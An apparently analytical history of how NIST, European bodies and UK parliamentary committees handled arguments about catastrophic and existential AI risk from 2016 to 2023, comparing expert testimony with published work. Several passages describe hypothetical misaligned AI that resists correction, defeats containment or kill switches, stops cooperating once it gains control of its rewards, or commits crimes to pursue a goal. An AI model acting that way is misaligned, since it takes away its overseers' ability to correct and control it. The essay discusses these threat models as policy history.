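A law that took effect in January 2021 required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST asked for comments that July and published a concept paper in December, then drafts in March and August 2022. People could comment on a draft and then see whether the wording had changed in the next one, which they could not do in the White House consultation of 2016.

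FLI asked NIST to account for unlikely but very harmful outcomes and for the alignment of increasingly general systems. GovAI, a research centre that grew out of FHI, commented on the first full draft. The most detailed proposals came from Berkeley. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), Anthony Barrett, Dan Hendrycks, Jessica Newman and Brandie Nonnecke recommended that developers look for possible misuse as well as intended uses, consider factors that could lead to catastrophe when assessing risks, and report their findings.

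The request to NIST differed from those most witnesses had made to legislators, because the staff could act on it without deciding whether superintelligence was coming. They only had to decide whether a company filling in a risk assessment should consider the worst outcomes as well as the most likely ones, which is ordinary practice in industries such as nuclear power.

The approach seems to have had some success. In the final version, published in January 2023, NIST recognised that risks could be long-term or unlikely. It also advised developers to safely stop building and deploying a system where "catastrophic risks are present" until they can manage them. This is close to what the Berkeley group wanted, and it resembles the pause that Musk had told the governors only a regulator could enforce. But NIST is not a regulator, so a company that ignores the advice does not break any rule, and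 the framework contains no test for when a catastrophic risk is present.

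## Parliaments and commissions in continental Europe, 2016–2022

On 31 May 2016, a week after Cotton-Barratt spoke to British MPs, Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, gave the European Parliament's legal affairs committee a draft resolution on robots. Most of it concerned who should pay when a robot causes harm, but one of its recitals (opening background statements) was about human survival.

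### The recital on human control

Delvaux (2016), in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, wrote that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". Delvaux warned that if people did not prepare, this might challenge "humanity's capacity to control its own creation", and perhaps also its ability to decide its own destiny and survive. The Commons committee wrote nothing so direct in its own text that October. Like most witnesses in Britain and America, though, Delvaux did not explain why a more intelligent machine would be hard to control.

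It is not clear who persuaded Delvaux to include it. The committee had set up a working group on robotics in January 2015. The European Parliament's *Working Group on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* page describes exchanges of views with academic experts and lists three meetings in 2016, but does not list any witnesses. Delvaux acknowledged experts "from very diverse backgrounds" without naming them. The committee also held a hearing on 21 April 2016, which covered safety, liability and risk management, according to EU Reporter.

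The European Parliament's draft programme for a workshop with national parliaments on 17 October 2016 is the best evidence of whom the committee wanted to hear. The first session was to address whether AI would "bring in utopia or destruction". The programme lists Francesca Rossi of IBM, on maximising the benefits of AI, and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, on common rules and values. Both had signed an open letter on AI research that FLI released in January 2015. The keynote speech, "Artificial Intelligence as a threat for human development", did not yet have a speaker.

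By then, other members of the European Parliament (MEPs) wanted to change Delvaux's recital. The amendments that the European Parliament published that month include five to this one sentence:

| Who proposed it | The change |
|---|---|
| Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg | Delete the recital |
| Axel Voss | Keep "a few decades" but cut everything about control and survival |
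| Angel Dzhambazki | Make the danger depend on a failure to monitor AI closely, and place it "at some future point" |
| Notis Marias | Have AI surpass people only "to some degree" |
| Mady Delvaux | Keep the danger but replace "a few decades" with "a long-term perspective" |

None of them gave a written reason. Voss wanted to delete the mention of danger but keep the date, while Delvaux was willing to drop the date if the danger stayed in. The committee removed both. *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017) retains only the possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". The full Parliament adopted those words on 16 February 2017. Marias had also proposed a recital citing Stephen Hawking's objections to AI, but the committee did not use it.

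In its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the European Parliament cut the draft's reason for worrying about advanced AI but added two provisions that address that worry. Delvaux's draft had asked for research programmes with "short-term verification of the outcomes". MEPs asked instead for research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities", and called it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times". This was probably a good trade, although the resolution was only a request, because Parliament cannot propose laws itself and has to ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to do so.

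The MEPs were also thinking mainly of robots. Their definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support", or some kind of body. Five months later, Musk told the American governors that he worried most about an intelligence without a body. A language model running in a data centre would not meet the definition, so the MEPs' proposed register of advanced robots would presumably have missed the systems that now cause most concern.

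MEPs wrote that Asimov's laws must apply to the people who design, make and operate robots, because the laws cannot be converted into machine code. This was more useful than Jaime Carbonell's answer to Congress the following year, that Asimov "got it right". In an annex, the committee told designers to include "kill switches", but did not discuss whether a capable system might have a reason to stop people from using them.

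### The French case for "demystifying" AI

A month after the vote in Strasbourg, the French parliament's science office, OPECST, reached a much firmer view. The office serves both chambers, and its two rapporteurs were Claude de Ganay, a deputy, and Dominique Gillot, a senator. They had met Nick Bostrom and his colleague Stuart Armstrong, which gave them better access to the argument about superintelligence than most legislators of the period had.

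De Ganay and Gillot (2017), in *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée*, quoted Armstrong's warning that human-level AI might arrive "sooner than expected". They also described Google researchers' findings that two neural networks had worked out how to encrypt messages without being taught, and that a translation system seemed to have developed an internal language. These were reasonable examples of systems doing things their designers had not planned, but the rapporteurs went on to call theories of the singularity a "dystopian prophetism" that nobody could prove scientifically.

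The rapporteurs named Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked for Google, as the main person spreading the idea of existential risk, and found it puzzling that Google employed him. Kurzweil was an odd choice, since he has mostly looked forward to the singularity and is best known for forecasts that include human immortality. Bostrom had written the standard book on the danger, as the rapporteurs noted in a footnote.

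Their case against taking superintelligence seriously had three main parts:

- Nobody can prove when it will come. De Ganay and Gillot accepted that it made no sense to deny the possibility of human-level AI, but thought it just as unreasonable to say that it was imminent or to give a date. Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind also told them that a date was impossible to predict.
- Human intelligence is more than calculation. It involves emotions and a body, and they found Searle's Chinese room persuasive evidence that a computer only simulates understanding.
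- Victories over people at games are misleading. Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist in Paris, pointed out that there were a hundred engineers behind the Go program. The program could not tell a cat from a dog either, which any human beginner at Go can do.

The third point was fair about the AI of 2017. The second has the same weakness as Lord Giddens's version in the Lords that October. The first counts against the rapporteurs' own conclusion, because if nobody can say when human-level AI will arrive, they cannot rule out its arriving fairly soon. Yet in the official English summary of *Toward a Controlled, Useful and Demystified Artificial Intelligence*, de Ganay and Gillot wrote that superintelligence was not a risk in the short to medium term and that its imminence was "just a fantasy". They called the long-term threat "uncertain", which fits their evidence much better.

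They were harsher about FLI's open letter, which they blamed for bringing AI into public debate in 2015. They wrote that there was "no scientific basis or serious argument" behind it and that it had fed irrational fears. That was unfair, because FLI published the letter with a paper setting out research problems, including how to keep control of advanced systems, and the signatories included Rossi and Shanahan, whom the European Parliament had invited.

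The rapporteurs responded to these fears by proposing to "demystify" AI. Four of their 15 proposals came under that heading: teaching computing in schools, running public information campaigns with exhibitions and television programmes, explaining the practical effects of AI, and being vigilant about "extravagant and alarmist" uses of the idea. Their first proposal was to avoid excessive legal constraints on research. Teaching people more about AI was sensible, since many did confuse it with film robots. But better information would not necessarily reassure them, as Armstrong knew a good deal about AI and was still worried.

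OPECST adopted the report unanimously on 14 March 2017. At that meeting its president, Jean-Yves Le Déaut, said that every robot and AI-based machine must stay under human control. Gillot replied, "Yes! It's the 'red button'." She said the point was already in the report and agreed to repeat it in the conclusion. The phrase may have come from Armstrong, who worked with DeepMind on a "big red button" of this kind. He treated it as a research problem, though the exchange makes it sound like a solution.

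De Ganay also told the meeting that the people they had met in Brussels did not know the White House and House of Commons reports existed. Gillot said the European Commission's experts had not taken up the subject and were less well informed than she and de Ganay were. De Ganay described Delvaux's resolution as a compromise and thought OPECST had more freedom to be objective.

### "Human in command" and a debate in Brussels

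The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which represents employers, trade unions and other groups, advises the EU's institutions. Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member of its workers' group, wrote its opinion on AI. *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), the Polish version in the EU's official journal, records that members adopted the opinion on 31 May by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions.

Muller identified 11 areas in which AI raised concerns for society, including superintelligence. She proposed a "human-in-command" approach in which "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times". According to the EESC's press release, she meant that people should keep technical control and also decide whether, when and how to use AI in daily life.

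This is a good principle, and its second half goes further than the red button because it lets people decide against building or using a system at all. As a reply to Bostrom, however, it depends on engineers being able to solve the control problem.

The best-documented debate on this question before a continental parliament took place in Brussels on 19 October 2017, nine days after Bostrom appeared before the Lords committee. STOA, the European Parliament's panel for assessing science and technology, hosted it. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the opening lecture, arguing that human life was getting better and that there was good reason to expect this to continue (STOA, 2018). Four speakers then discussed whether it was rational to be optimistic about AI.

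Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, was the most dismissive. According to STOA (2017), he argued that AI "does not, and will never," have the general intelligence needed to threaten humanity. Michael Wooldridge had made a weaker claim to the Lords, that general AI was "not in sight". Miles Brundage, who had reviewed Bostrom's book and was then working at Oxford, took a middle position. He thought AI might affect people's lives in many important ways and that people should think carefully about how to shape it.

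Olle Häggström, a Swedish statistician, thought a breakthrough to AGI was plausible enough to prepare for. He used Bostrom's account of machine goals to argue that AGI would not be safe by default. MEPs who attended could therefore hear something close to the third and fourth premises, which Bostrom had left out in London. Pinker's trend is not evidence against these premises, because it concerns problems that people have already learned to manage.

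The fourth speaker, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, was concerned about harm to machines as well as to people. He proposed banning research that aims at or risks creating artificial consciousness, because conscious machines might suffer. Bostrom raised a similar concern at the British Parliament the following July.

STOA had brought together four speakers who disagreed, but because the event was a workshop, nobody had to decide who was right. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018) collected their essays as "opinion pieces". Philip Boucher, of STOA's staff, wrote the introduction.

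A year later, Boucher (2019) was much less even-handed. *Why artificial intelligence matters* contrasted tools for diagnosing cancer with self-replicating robots that might have extreme consequences "centuries from now", and called the robots "a speculated and unlikely future". That may be true of such robots, but Häggström had not been talking about them, and the researchers in the surveys that British committees had heard about mostly expected human-level AI within decades. An MEP who read only this briefing would have had a poor idea of what the worried experts believed.

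### The larger inquiries, 2018–2022

Later bodies had more time and money, but their work shows less sign of the argument. In September 2017 the French government asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and deputy, to define a national strategy for AI. He published his report in March 2018, and President Macron announced the strategy at the end of that month. OPECST's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle* records a later hearing at which Villani praised the quality of de Ganay's work. The "demystifying" report thus became a starting point for French policy. It is not clear whether anyone put the opposite case to Villani.

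The German Bundestag set up an inquiry commission on AI in 2018, with politicians from every parliamentary group and experts from business, universities and civil society. *Enquete-Kommission KI veröffentlicht Ergebnisse*, by commission member Andreas Steier, gives the commission's full title, which refers to social responsibility and to economic, social and ecological potential. The commission published its final report on 28 October 2020. No witness there is known to have argued that AI might escape human control.

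The European Parliament created a special committee on AI in a digital age in 2020. Its rapporteur was Axel Voss, who four years earlier had tried to delete the references to control and survival from Delvaux's recital. *Navigating the AI frontier* (Chiappetta, 2023) analysed transcripts of the committee's hearings, but to study how MEPs thought about bias, discrimination and regulation. These subjects were urgent because the EU was then preparing its main law on AI.

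In June 2018 the European Commission appointed a group of 52 experts that included people concerned about advanced AI, among them Metzinger and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER and FLI. In a footnote to its April 2019 ethics guidelines, the group noted that some people saw AGI and superintelligence as long-term concerns and many others thought them unrealistic. Metzinger complained publicly that the group had given up its "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He had wanted these to include AI that people can no longer understand or control.

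The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated each system according to its intended purpose, such as sorting job applications or controlling a power grid. FLI objected that this did not suit general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which have no single purpose. Rules that applied only to particular uses would leave the companies that built such models with few duties, even though a flaw in one model could affect every product based on it.

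Like the comments to NIST, this argument did not depend on a belief in superintelligence, and officials could act on it by changing a draft. The final Act of 2024 does place duties on the makers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most capable. (A later section considers how much credit FLI deserves.)

MEPs now hear the older argument too. According to *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, by the campaign group PauseAI, Stuart Russell told them at a recent meeting in Brussels that "we are on a trajectory towards a loss of control". But the *Letter to the Conference of Presidents* (2026), a request to the European Parliament's leaders for a permanent committee on AI and robotics, mentions AGI and superintelligence as goals in a competition for "strategic supremacy" in which Europe is behind. The letter appears on the website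 of Dario Tamburrano, an Italian MEP who proposed amendments to Delvaux's draft in 2016.

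## British inquiries into extreme risks, 2020–2022

In October 2020, seven months into the Covid pandemic, the House of Lords appointed a select committee on how Britain assesses and plans for national emergencies. Advanced AI came back before Parliament through this committee, but only as one of several "extreme risks", alongside pandemics, solar storms and attacks on the electricity grid. The term is wider than existential risk because it also covers disasters that would kill a great many people but leave humanity able to recover.

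### How the committee came about

The Lords set up a few temporary committees each year on subjects that members propose, and Martin Rees wanted one on risk. Sam Hilton, who ran the secretariat of the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, helped him make the case, and in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* describes "working for Lord Rees on advocating for this committee to be set up". The group, which had hosted Bostrom's talk in Parliament in 2018, is not on the committee's list of witnesses, so its main contribution was probably this lobbying.

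Rees became one of the committee's 12 members. The declarations of interest in the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) show that two others, Lord Browne and Lord Triesman, were visiting researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Rees had co-founded. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the AI committee of 2017–2018, also joined. CSER counts two of its staff among the witnesses: Simon Beard and its executive director, Catherine Rhodes, whom the committee listed under a different Cambridge body.

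### Steam engines and bridges

The committee heard 85 witnesses in 29 sessions, one of which, on 13 January 2021, was about the risks of technology. Lord Arbuthnot, the chair, began with people's dependence on technology. The discussion soon settled on cyberattacks, disinformation and public trust, according to the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2021). Beard joked about sounding like "a doom-monger", but then talked about farming, electricity and climate change.

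The government's list of risks mentioned only two dangers from digital technology, cyberattacks and disinformation. Stephen Cave, who ran CSER's sister centre on AI, compared AI to steam power. He said a committee looking into steam engines 200 years ago might have worried about exploding boilers and hands caught in the gears, and missed industrial warfare, the growth of cities and the rise of communism. He wanted officials to start from the outcomes they most feared, such as civil unrest or the collapse of vital services, and then ask how AI might make each more likely.

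Comparing AI to a steam engine is a good way to think about a technology that affects everything, but a steam engine has no goals. Officials could follow all of Cave's advice without considering a system that resists correction.

Only John Thornhill, innovation editor of the *Financial Times*, mentioned existential risk from AI. In an answer about journalism, he said that expert views ranged from Stuart Russell's at one end to Rodney Brooks's at the other. Nobody pursued the point. Rees asked the panel to look "somewhat ahead in AI", but his question was about hackers and the people defending against them.

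Caroline Gorski of Rolls-Royce came closer to addressing advanced AI risk than the specialists did. She pointed out that an AI can behave exactly as its developers expect and still do appalling things. She also said that the public conversation about AI was not yet mature enough for proper questions about safety, and needed to mature quickly. Viscount Thurso replied, "That is a massive amount to digest," and the next question was about the support businesses needed from the government.

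When Lord Mair, an engineer, asked each witness for one recommendation, Beard said he wanted AI engineers to treat safety as part of the job, like a father who had built bridges and never called them "non-collapsing bridges". The idea is attractive, but bridge-builders have centuries of collapses to learn from, and Beard had just compared the understanding of AI to that of quantum mechanics in 1930.

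Thornhill had also suggested that science-fiction writers might be better than policy analysts at anticipating how technologies could combine, whereas witnesses in 2016 had mostly wanted legislators to think less about science fiction. The committee later questioned three novelists.

### CSER and the two-year window

CSER's *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, followed on 28 January. It used "extreme risks" to cover both existential and global catastrophic risks. A global catastrophe would kill at least 10% of humanity, or more than 10 million people on a looser definition. Covid had killed about two million people by then, which was below even the looser threshold.

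They recommended analysing every extreme risk in three parts:

- The critical system that it damages. They recognised seven levels of these, from a habitable physical environment up to institutions and technologies.
- The way the damage spreads around the world.
- The reasons people fail to prevent or contain it.

A new disease, for example, attacks the human body, spreads through transport networks and becomes a catastrophe if governments are slow to notice it. Avin and colleagues did not analyse AI in this way. The target and the means of spread would be easy to identify, since a misaligned system might disable institutions and spread through computer networks. The failure to contain it is harder to analyse, because on Bostrom's account such a system, unlike a virus, would have a reason to defeat attempts at containment.

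The submission mentions AI several times, usually alongside other subjects. It presents AI, along with biotechnology, as a possible cause of disaster. It also describes AI as a military technology that should be kept away from nuclear weapons and as a tool that might help in a crisis. Avin and colleagues did not mention superintelligence or misalignment, and came closest when they cited a paper on the warning signs of "transformative progress" in AI. This was a large change from 2017, when CSER's evidence to the Lords AI committee included a section on catastrophic risk from future advances.

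They also did not name the National Risk Register, the public version of the government's secret National Security Risk Assessment. They asked only that "any government risk assessment process" be able to handle global catastrophic and existential risks. Hilton explained why the existing process could not:

1. It considered only what might happen within two years. The government had shortened this from five years in 2019. A technology that was harmless now but might be deadly in 20 years therefore did not qualify.
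2. It left out anything less likely than about once in 100,000 years, even where nobody could estimate the likelihood with any confidence.
3. It scored the number of deaths from one to five, and everything above 1,000 deaths scored five. Hilton calculated that Covid would have scored seven or eight if the scale had continued. On the same pattern, the death of everyone in Britain would score 11.

The first of these was probably the most important for AI. Officials could leave out superintelligence if they thought, correctly, that it would not arrive by 2023, even if they considered it likely eventually.

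### Ord's one in ten

Toby Ord of FHI was much more direct than CSER. His *Three lines of defence* gave the committee the full table of estimates from *The Precipice*.

| Cause of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
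| All natural disasters, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes, including some not shown here | 1 in 6 |

On these figures, AI is 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war and slightly more dangerous than everything else put together. If Ord's risk were spread evenly over the century, it would come to about 1 in 950 a year, roughly 100 times the government's threshold for likelihood. (He did not claim that it was spread evenly, and a risk that comes mostly later would still fall outside the two-year window.)

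Ord's one-page summary gave the total risk as one in six and then listed pandemics, climate change, nuclear conflict and unaligned AI, in that order. The figure for AI was in an annex, where a hurried reader could easily have missed it. Ord called the numbers there "rough personal estimates" and said other experts would differ.

Ord's evidence also included the third premise of the argument, but not the fourth. In a list of research topics, Ord warned that a very capable system told to "maximise the amount of money in this bank account" might commit crimes to do it. Another topic was assurance, since the usual methods of testing safety-critical equipment don't generally work on deep learning.

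Most of the document was about how government should be organised. Ord borrowed the "three lines of defence" model that companies use to manage risk. Small units in each department would deal with particular risks, a new deputy national security adviser would oversee them, and an independent institute would audit the whole system. Together these would cost £8.26 million a year. The AI unit would have three civil servants and cost £260,000, about half as much as the biological security unit. However, AI would receive more than half of the separate budget for first projects.

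Ord added that philanthropists might contribute around £5 million and that about 20 experts were interested in working for the new bodies. This answered the objection that the government lacked the money and staff, but it also meant that people who already believed in the danger would help fund and staff the bodies that assessed it.

Ord did not appear in person, so no peer could ask him how he had arrived at his one-in-ten estimate. The question was an obvious one, since Ord himself had raised the lack of a track record in 2014. FHI's two oral witnesses, Piers Millett and Cassidy Nelson, were biosecurity specialists. Hilton advised the committee not to put much weight on speculative likelihoods and to ask instead how vulnerable the country was. Officials probably found this more persuasive, since it didn't require them to accept anyone's estimate.

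### "Future Proof"

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, is also missing from the list of witnesses. It made its case in its own report, *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), that June, as the committee was finishing its hearings. The report includes many of the proposals that Ord had already sent to the Lords. Its opening pages carry endorsements from Rees and Browne, who were still sitting on the committee.

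Jess Whittlestone of CSER, Jade Leung of OpenAI and Markus Anderljung of FHI's governance centre contributed to the chapter on AI. They began with existing systems and sorted the dangers into misuse, accidents and slow changes to society, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power. They then turned to human-level AI, which would be an extreme risk if it did not share human objectives. They cited a survey in which hundreds of scientists gave a median date of 2040 for human-level AI, about two decades earlier than the date in the survey that critics of the Lords' AI report had quoted in 2018. The gap suggests that such estimates depend heavily on who is asked and how.

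| What *Future Proof* asked for | Yearly cost | Would it help with a misaligned AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Better tracking of AI progress | £600,000 | Yes, by giving some warning |
| More AI specialists in government | £1.5 million | Indirectly |
| No AI in the control of nuclear weapons | Not given | Partly, by limiting the damage |
| Security tests throughout a system's life | £200,000 | Partly |
| A new official definition of autonomous weapons | Not given | No |
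| Free computing power for safety research and other public benefits | £35 million | Yes, if safety researchers got enough of it |
| More research on AI safety | Not given | Yes |

The computing power cost far more than the rest, but it addressed a real obstacle. Ord had told the Lords that most recent breakthroughs needed more computing power than universities could afford, so companies largely decided what researchers studied.

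The Ministry of Defence counted a weapon as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent". Ord thought this was close to requiring human-level intelligence, and that no weapon in development would meet the definition. The definition may help explain how British diplomats in Geneva could say in 2015 that such weapons might never exist.

### The resilience strategy

In July 2021 the government asked for public comments on a new National Resilience Strategy. On 22 September, while CSER was preparing its reply, the government published its National AI Strategy, in which it said it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. It also made the Office for AI responsible for coordinating work across departments to assess long-term risks. CSER had not been as explicit about long-term AI risk in its evidence to the Lords that January.

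CSER replied five days later. In *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) praised that commitment and were pleased that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, had just quoted Ord in a speech to the UN. They were less satisfied with the resilience plans, in which officials had recognised existential risks as a separate category, but only in a later section. They wanted these risks included in the strategy's opening statement of purpose, and asked how the strategy would deal with dangers that might arise after its target date of 2030. They also wanted the government to explain how the resilience and AI strategies fitted together.

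The last request was useful because the AI Strategy committed officials to assessing the long-term risk, while the resilience strategy was supposed to prepare the country for whatever they found. Without a link between the two, one department could take misaligned AI seriously while the officials responsible for emergencies continued to look only two years ahead.

### "Preparing for Extreme Risks"

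The House of Lords committee published its report on 3 December 2021. In the summary, it warned about the "malicious deployment" of new technologies, again a concern about misuse, but did not mention AI by name. The committee had chosen to take evidence on AI, among other subjects, but did not give it a section or case study of its own, as it did for climate change, space weather, an Icelandic volcano and a damaged reservoir in Derbyshire.

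The peers also defined extreme risk much more loosely than CSER had. An event qualified if it would cause widespread damage and compromise the government's "strategic objectives", and its possible effects included "significant loss of life". This makes sense for a committee concerned with floods and power cuts as well as catastrophes, but it puts human extinction in the same category as a bad regional emergency. The definition omits whether humanity could recover, the distinction that mattered most to Bostrom and Ord.

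The committee's most important proposal for AI was that the government look five years ahead instead of two, and add a 15-year assessment for slow, unlikely or unpredictable risks. A 15-year assessment made in 2021 would have run to 2036. The survey in *Future Proof* had put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50%, so officials would have had to consider a substantial chance of its arriving within the period. The peers also asked for risks to be scored by the country's vulnerability to them as well as their likelihood, much as Hilton had suggested.

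The committee proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience and a Government Chief Risk Officer. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* cites both proposals approvingly. Hilton, Ord and Belfield had asked another parliamentary inquiry for an independent risk officer. People worried about AI therefore got much of what they wanted on how government should be organised, although the committee said little about AI itself.

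On 17 March 2022, ministers replied in the UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* that they agreed "with the spirit" of the report, a phrase that committed them to little. The 2023 National Risk Register used a five-year horizon for accidents and natural hazards, but still only a two-year horizon for malicious threats. It also described AI as a chronic risk, which the government assesses separately from sudden emergencies.

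The Lords debated the report on 12 January 2023. According to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), one committee member had joined hoping to deal with existential risks, particularly from technologies such as AI. The member said the country had instead "rarely been thinking beyond a two-year timeframe" and that its system was "completely deficient" at planning for long-term risks.

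### The Commons inquiry of autumn 2022

In October 2022 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which had questioned Cotton-Barratt in 2016, opened an inquiry into AI governance. It set a deadline of 25 November for written evidence, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The committee asked about transparency, the review of decisions made with AI, and whether existing law was adequate. As in 2016, anyone who wanted to write about loss of control had to do so within an inquiry on other subjects.

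On 25 January 2023, Michael Cohen, an Oxford researcher, told MPs on the committee that superhuman AI could kill everyone, a much blunter warning than anything Cotton-Barratt had said. To explain why a capable system might stop cooperating, he compared training an AI with rewards to training a dog with treats. He said that a dog that finds the treat cupboard no longer needs to do what its owner wants.

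## How the argument changed between academic writing and testimony

Cohen used the story about the dog and the treat cupboard to explain to MPs why a capable AI might stop cooperating with people. Earlier witnesses had mostly left this explanation out of their evidence, even when they or their colleagues had published it. Five official texts show the omission: the UN talks by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark in 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt's answers to MPs in 2016, Bostrom's answers to the Lords in 2017, and Greg Brockman's statements to Congress in 2016 and 2018.

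### Five official texts compared

In this table, "stated" means an official who had never read Bostrom would have understood the premise. "Hinted at" means probably only someone who already knew the argument would have recognised it. The UN marks are based on accounts that quote only a few sentences of the talks, so they are less certain than the rest. Brockman's marks are based on his written statements.

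| Premise | UN talks, 2015 | Cotton-Barratt, 2016 | Brockman, 2016 | Bostrom, 2017 | Brockman, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Machines may reach human-level intelligence | Stated | Stated | Hinted at | Hinted at | Stated |
| 2. They may then pass it, perhaps quickly | Stated | Hinted at | Absent | Hinted at | Hinted at |
| 3. High intelligence does not guarantee good goals | Hinted at | Stated | Absent | Absent | Stated |
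| 4. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and resist correction | Hinted at | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 5. A failure could be irreversible | Stated | Hinted at | Absent | Absent | Hinted at |

Some version of human-level AI appears in all five testimonies. At the UN, according to Gizmodo, Bostrom described "plausible scenarios" in which superintelligent systems become very powerful, which assumes human-level AI. Cotton-Barratt gave MPs survey estimates of when it would arrive. In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, Brockman told senators in 2016 that general systems would handle many tasks but did not compare them with people, though he did give a range of dates in person. Bostrom told the Lords only of the "more radical visions of what will happen if one really succeeds". In his 2018 statement, Brockman defined AGI and argued that it might come sooner than most people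 expect.

The UN talks were again the plainest about machines overtaking people, since superintelligence was their subject. Cotton-Barratt asked MPs to imagine "much more powerful systems" without adding that these might be more intelligent than people. Brockman's 2016 statement does not mention machines overtaking people. Bostrom mentioned a "transition to the machine intelligence era" to the Lords. *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, had used almost the same phrase for the arrival of superintelligence, but probably few peers knew that. In 2018 Brockman expected AGI to outperform people at most work and speed up growth, but through "teams of creative computers partnering with creative humans" rather than through machines improving themselves.

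The premise about goals is harder to find in the testimony. Bostrom told the UN that the obvious ways of controlling a superintelligence fail, which implies that it would not behave well by default, but Gizmodo's account includes no explanation. Cotton-Barratt told MPs not to assume that aligning machines with human interests would be easy. In 2016 Brockman asked for work on "safety" without describing anything that could be unsafe. Bostrom warned the Lords that a robot able to do one human task may be unable to do others that a person could, but he made no similar point about motives. In his 2018 statement, Brockman compared a badly specified goal to the collapse of Bear Stearns.

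None of the five texts says that a system might resist correction. The UN talks come closest, since they describe a "control problem" that defeats the obvious solutions, which suggests a system that is hard to restrain. Cotton-Barratt wanted machines to consult people about large plans, but did not say that a machine might have a reason to avoid doing so. Brockman's example in 2016 was the internet's poor security, which is a problem of keeping intruders out. Bostrom said nothing on the subject to the Lords. In 2018 Brockman mentioned a technique that would let people monitor advanced systems, but did not say that a system might try to defeat it.

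Bostrom was the only speaker to state that a failure could be permanent, when he defined existential risk at the UN as including extinction. Cotton-Barratt repeated Stephen Hawking's line that AI could be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and added that it might also fall somewhere in between. Brockman's 2016 comparison to the internet involved mistakes that are expensive but repairable. Bostrom wanted Britain to develop AI "safely", but did not tell the Lords what an unsafe outcome might be. Brockman warned in 2018 that people might reach a world they did not want before they noticed, but he did not say that this could be permanent.

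Another reader might change several of these marks by one step, but the fourth row would still be the emptiest. That gap matters most because, without the premise in that row, a misaligned AI sounds like faulty software, which people normally notice, switch off and fix.

### What the witnesses published

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* covers all five premises at length, so it contrasts obviously with his evidence to the Lords. His policy work is a fairer comparison, because he wrote it for readers who cared about government. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn call superintelligence a "speculative" prospect and decline to argue that it is likely. They assume it will arrive this century, and suggest that anyone who finds the assumption mistaken can read the paper as an intellectual exercise. Bostrom had therefore become more careful in print too, since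 their earlier abstract opened with the claim that superintelligence "could plausibly be developed in the coming decades or century".

However, Bostrom and his co-authors were cautious about different things from Cotton-Barratt. They would not argue for a date, but they wrote that the risk of destruction, including human extinction, would plausibly not be very small. Cotton-Barratt gave MPs dates but left out extinction. Officials therefore heard the dates, which were the easiest part of the argument to dispute, without hearing why they mattered.

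The paper also contains a method that might have suited a committee. Bostrom and colleagues avoided choosing between political ideologies by asking how superintelligence should change the priorities of people who hold any of them. The weight a government should give an aim, such as economic equality, would depend on the weight it gives that aim now and on the special circumstances of superintelligence. Those circumstances might simply add something to the current weight, so that socialists and free-marketeers would both move in the same direction from different starting points. They call this a "vector field", after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point. On safety, the arrows point towards more effort, whatever a government's politics. They acknowledge that turning the arrows into policies would take further work.

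Some of what Bostrom and his co-authors wrote would have been much more awkward to tell the Lords. They discuss a "doomsday device" that might be cheap to build once invented, and suggest that it might sometimes be better to favour paths where one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage and can stabilise the world. Bostrom told the Lords that AI should benefit more than one company or nation. These views are compatible, since one actor could use its power for everybody, but a peer who had heard both would surely have asked which actor he meant.

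The paper also helps explain why Bostrom doubted the case for faster progress in 2014 but described Canada's AI strategy so approvingly in 2017. He and his co-authors wanted humanity to reach its full potential eventually, but also soon enough for people now alive to benefit. Superintelligence might make human lives far longer, so people who care mainly about surviving may want it quickly, while those who care mainly about the distant future can wait. Bostrom's view was consistent with both pieces of advice, but he gave each committee only one of them, without the reasoning that connects them.

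Bostrom was much blunter with AI researchers than with the Lords. In slides dated January 2017, Bostrom (2017) lists several conditions that each lead to "doom". One is that making an AI safe takes significant extra work after the AI is finished. Another is that running it safely makes it perform worse at first. Presumably the worry is that a careless developer would then overtake a careful one. He advised staying open for now, but said trusted leading groups should prepare to coordinate or even pool their research, and "create ability not to share science and algorithms". Nine months later, he recommended to the Lords that industry and universities collaborate and that government data be easier to use.

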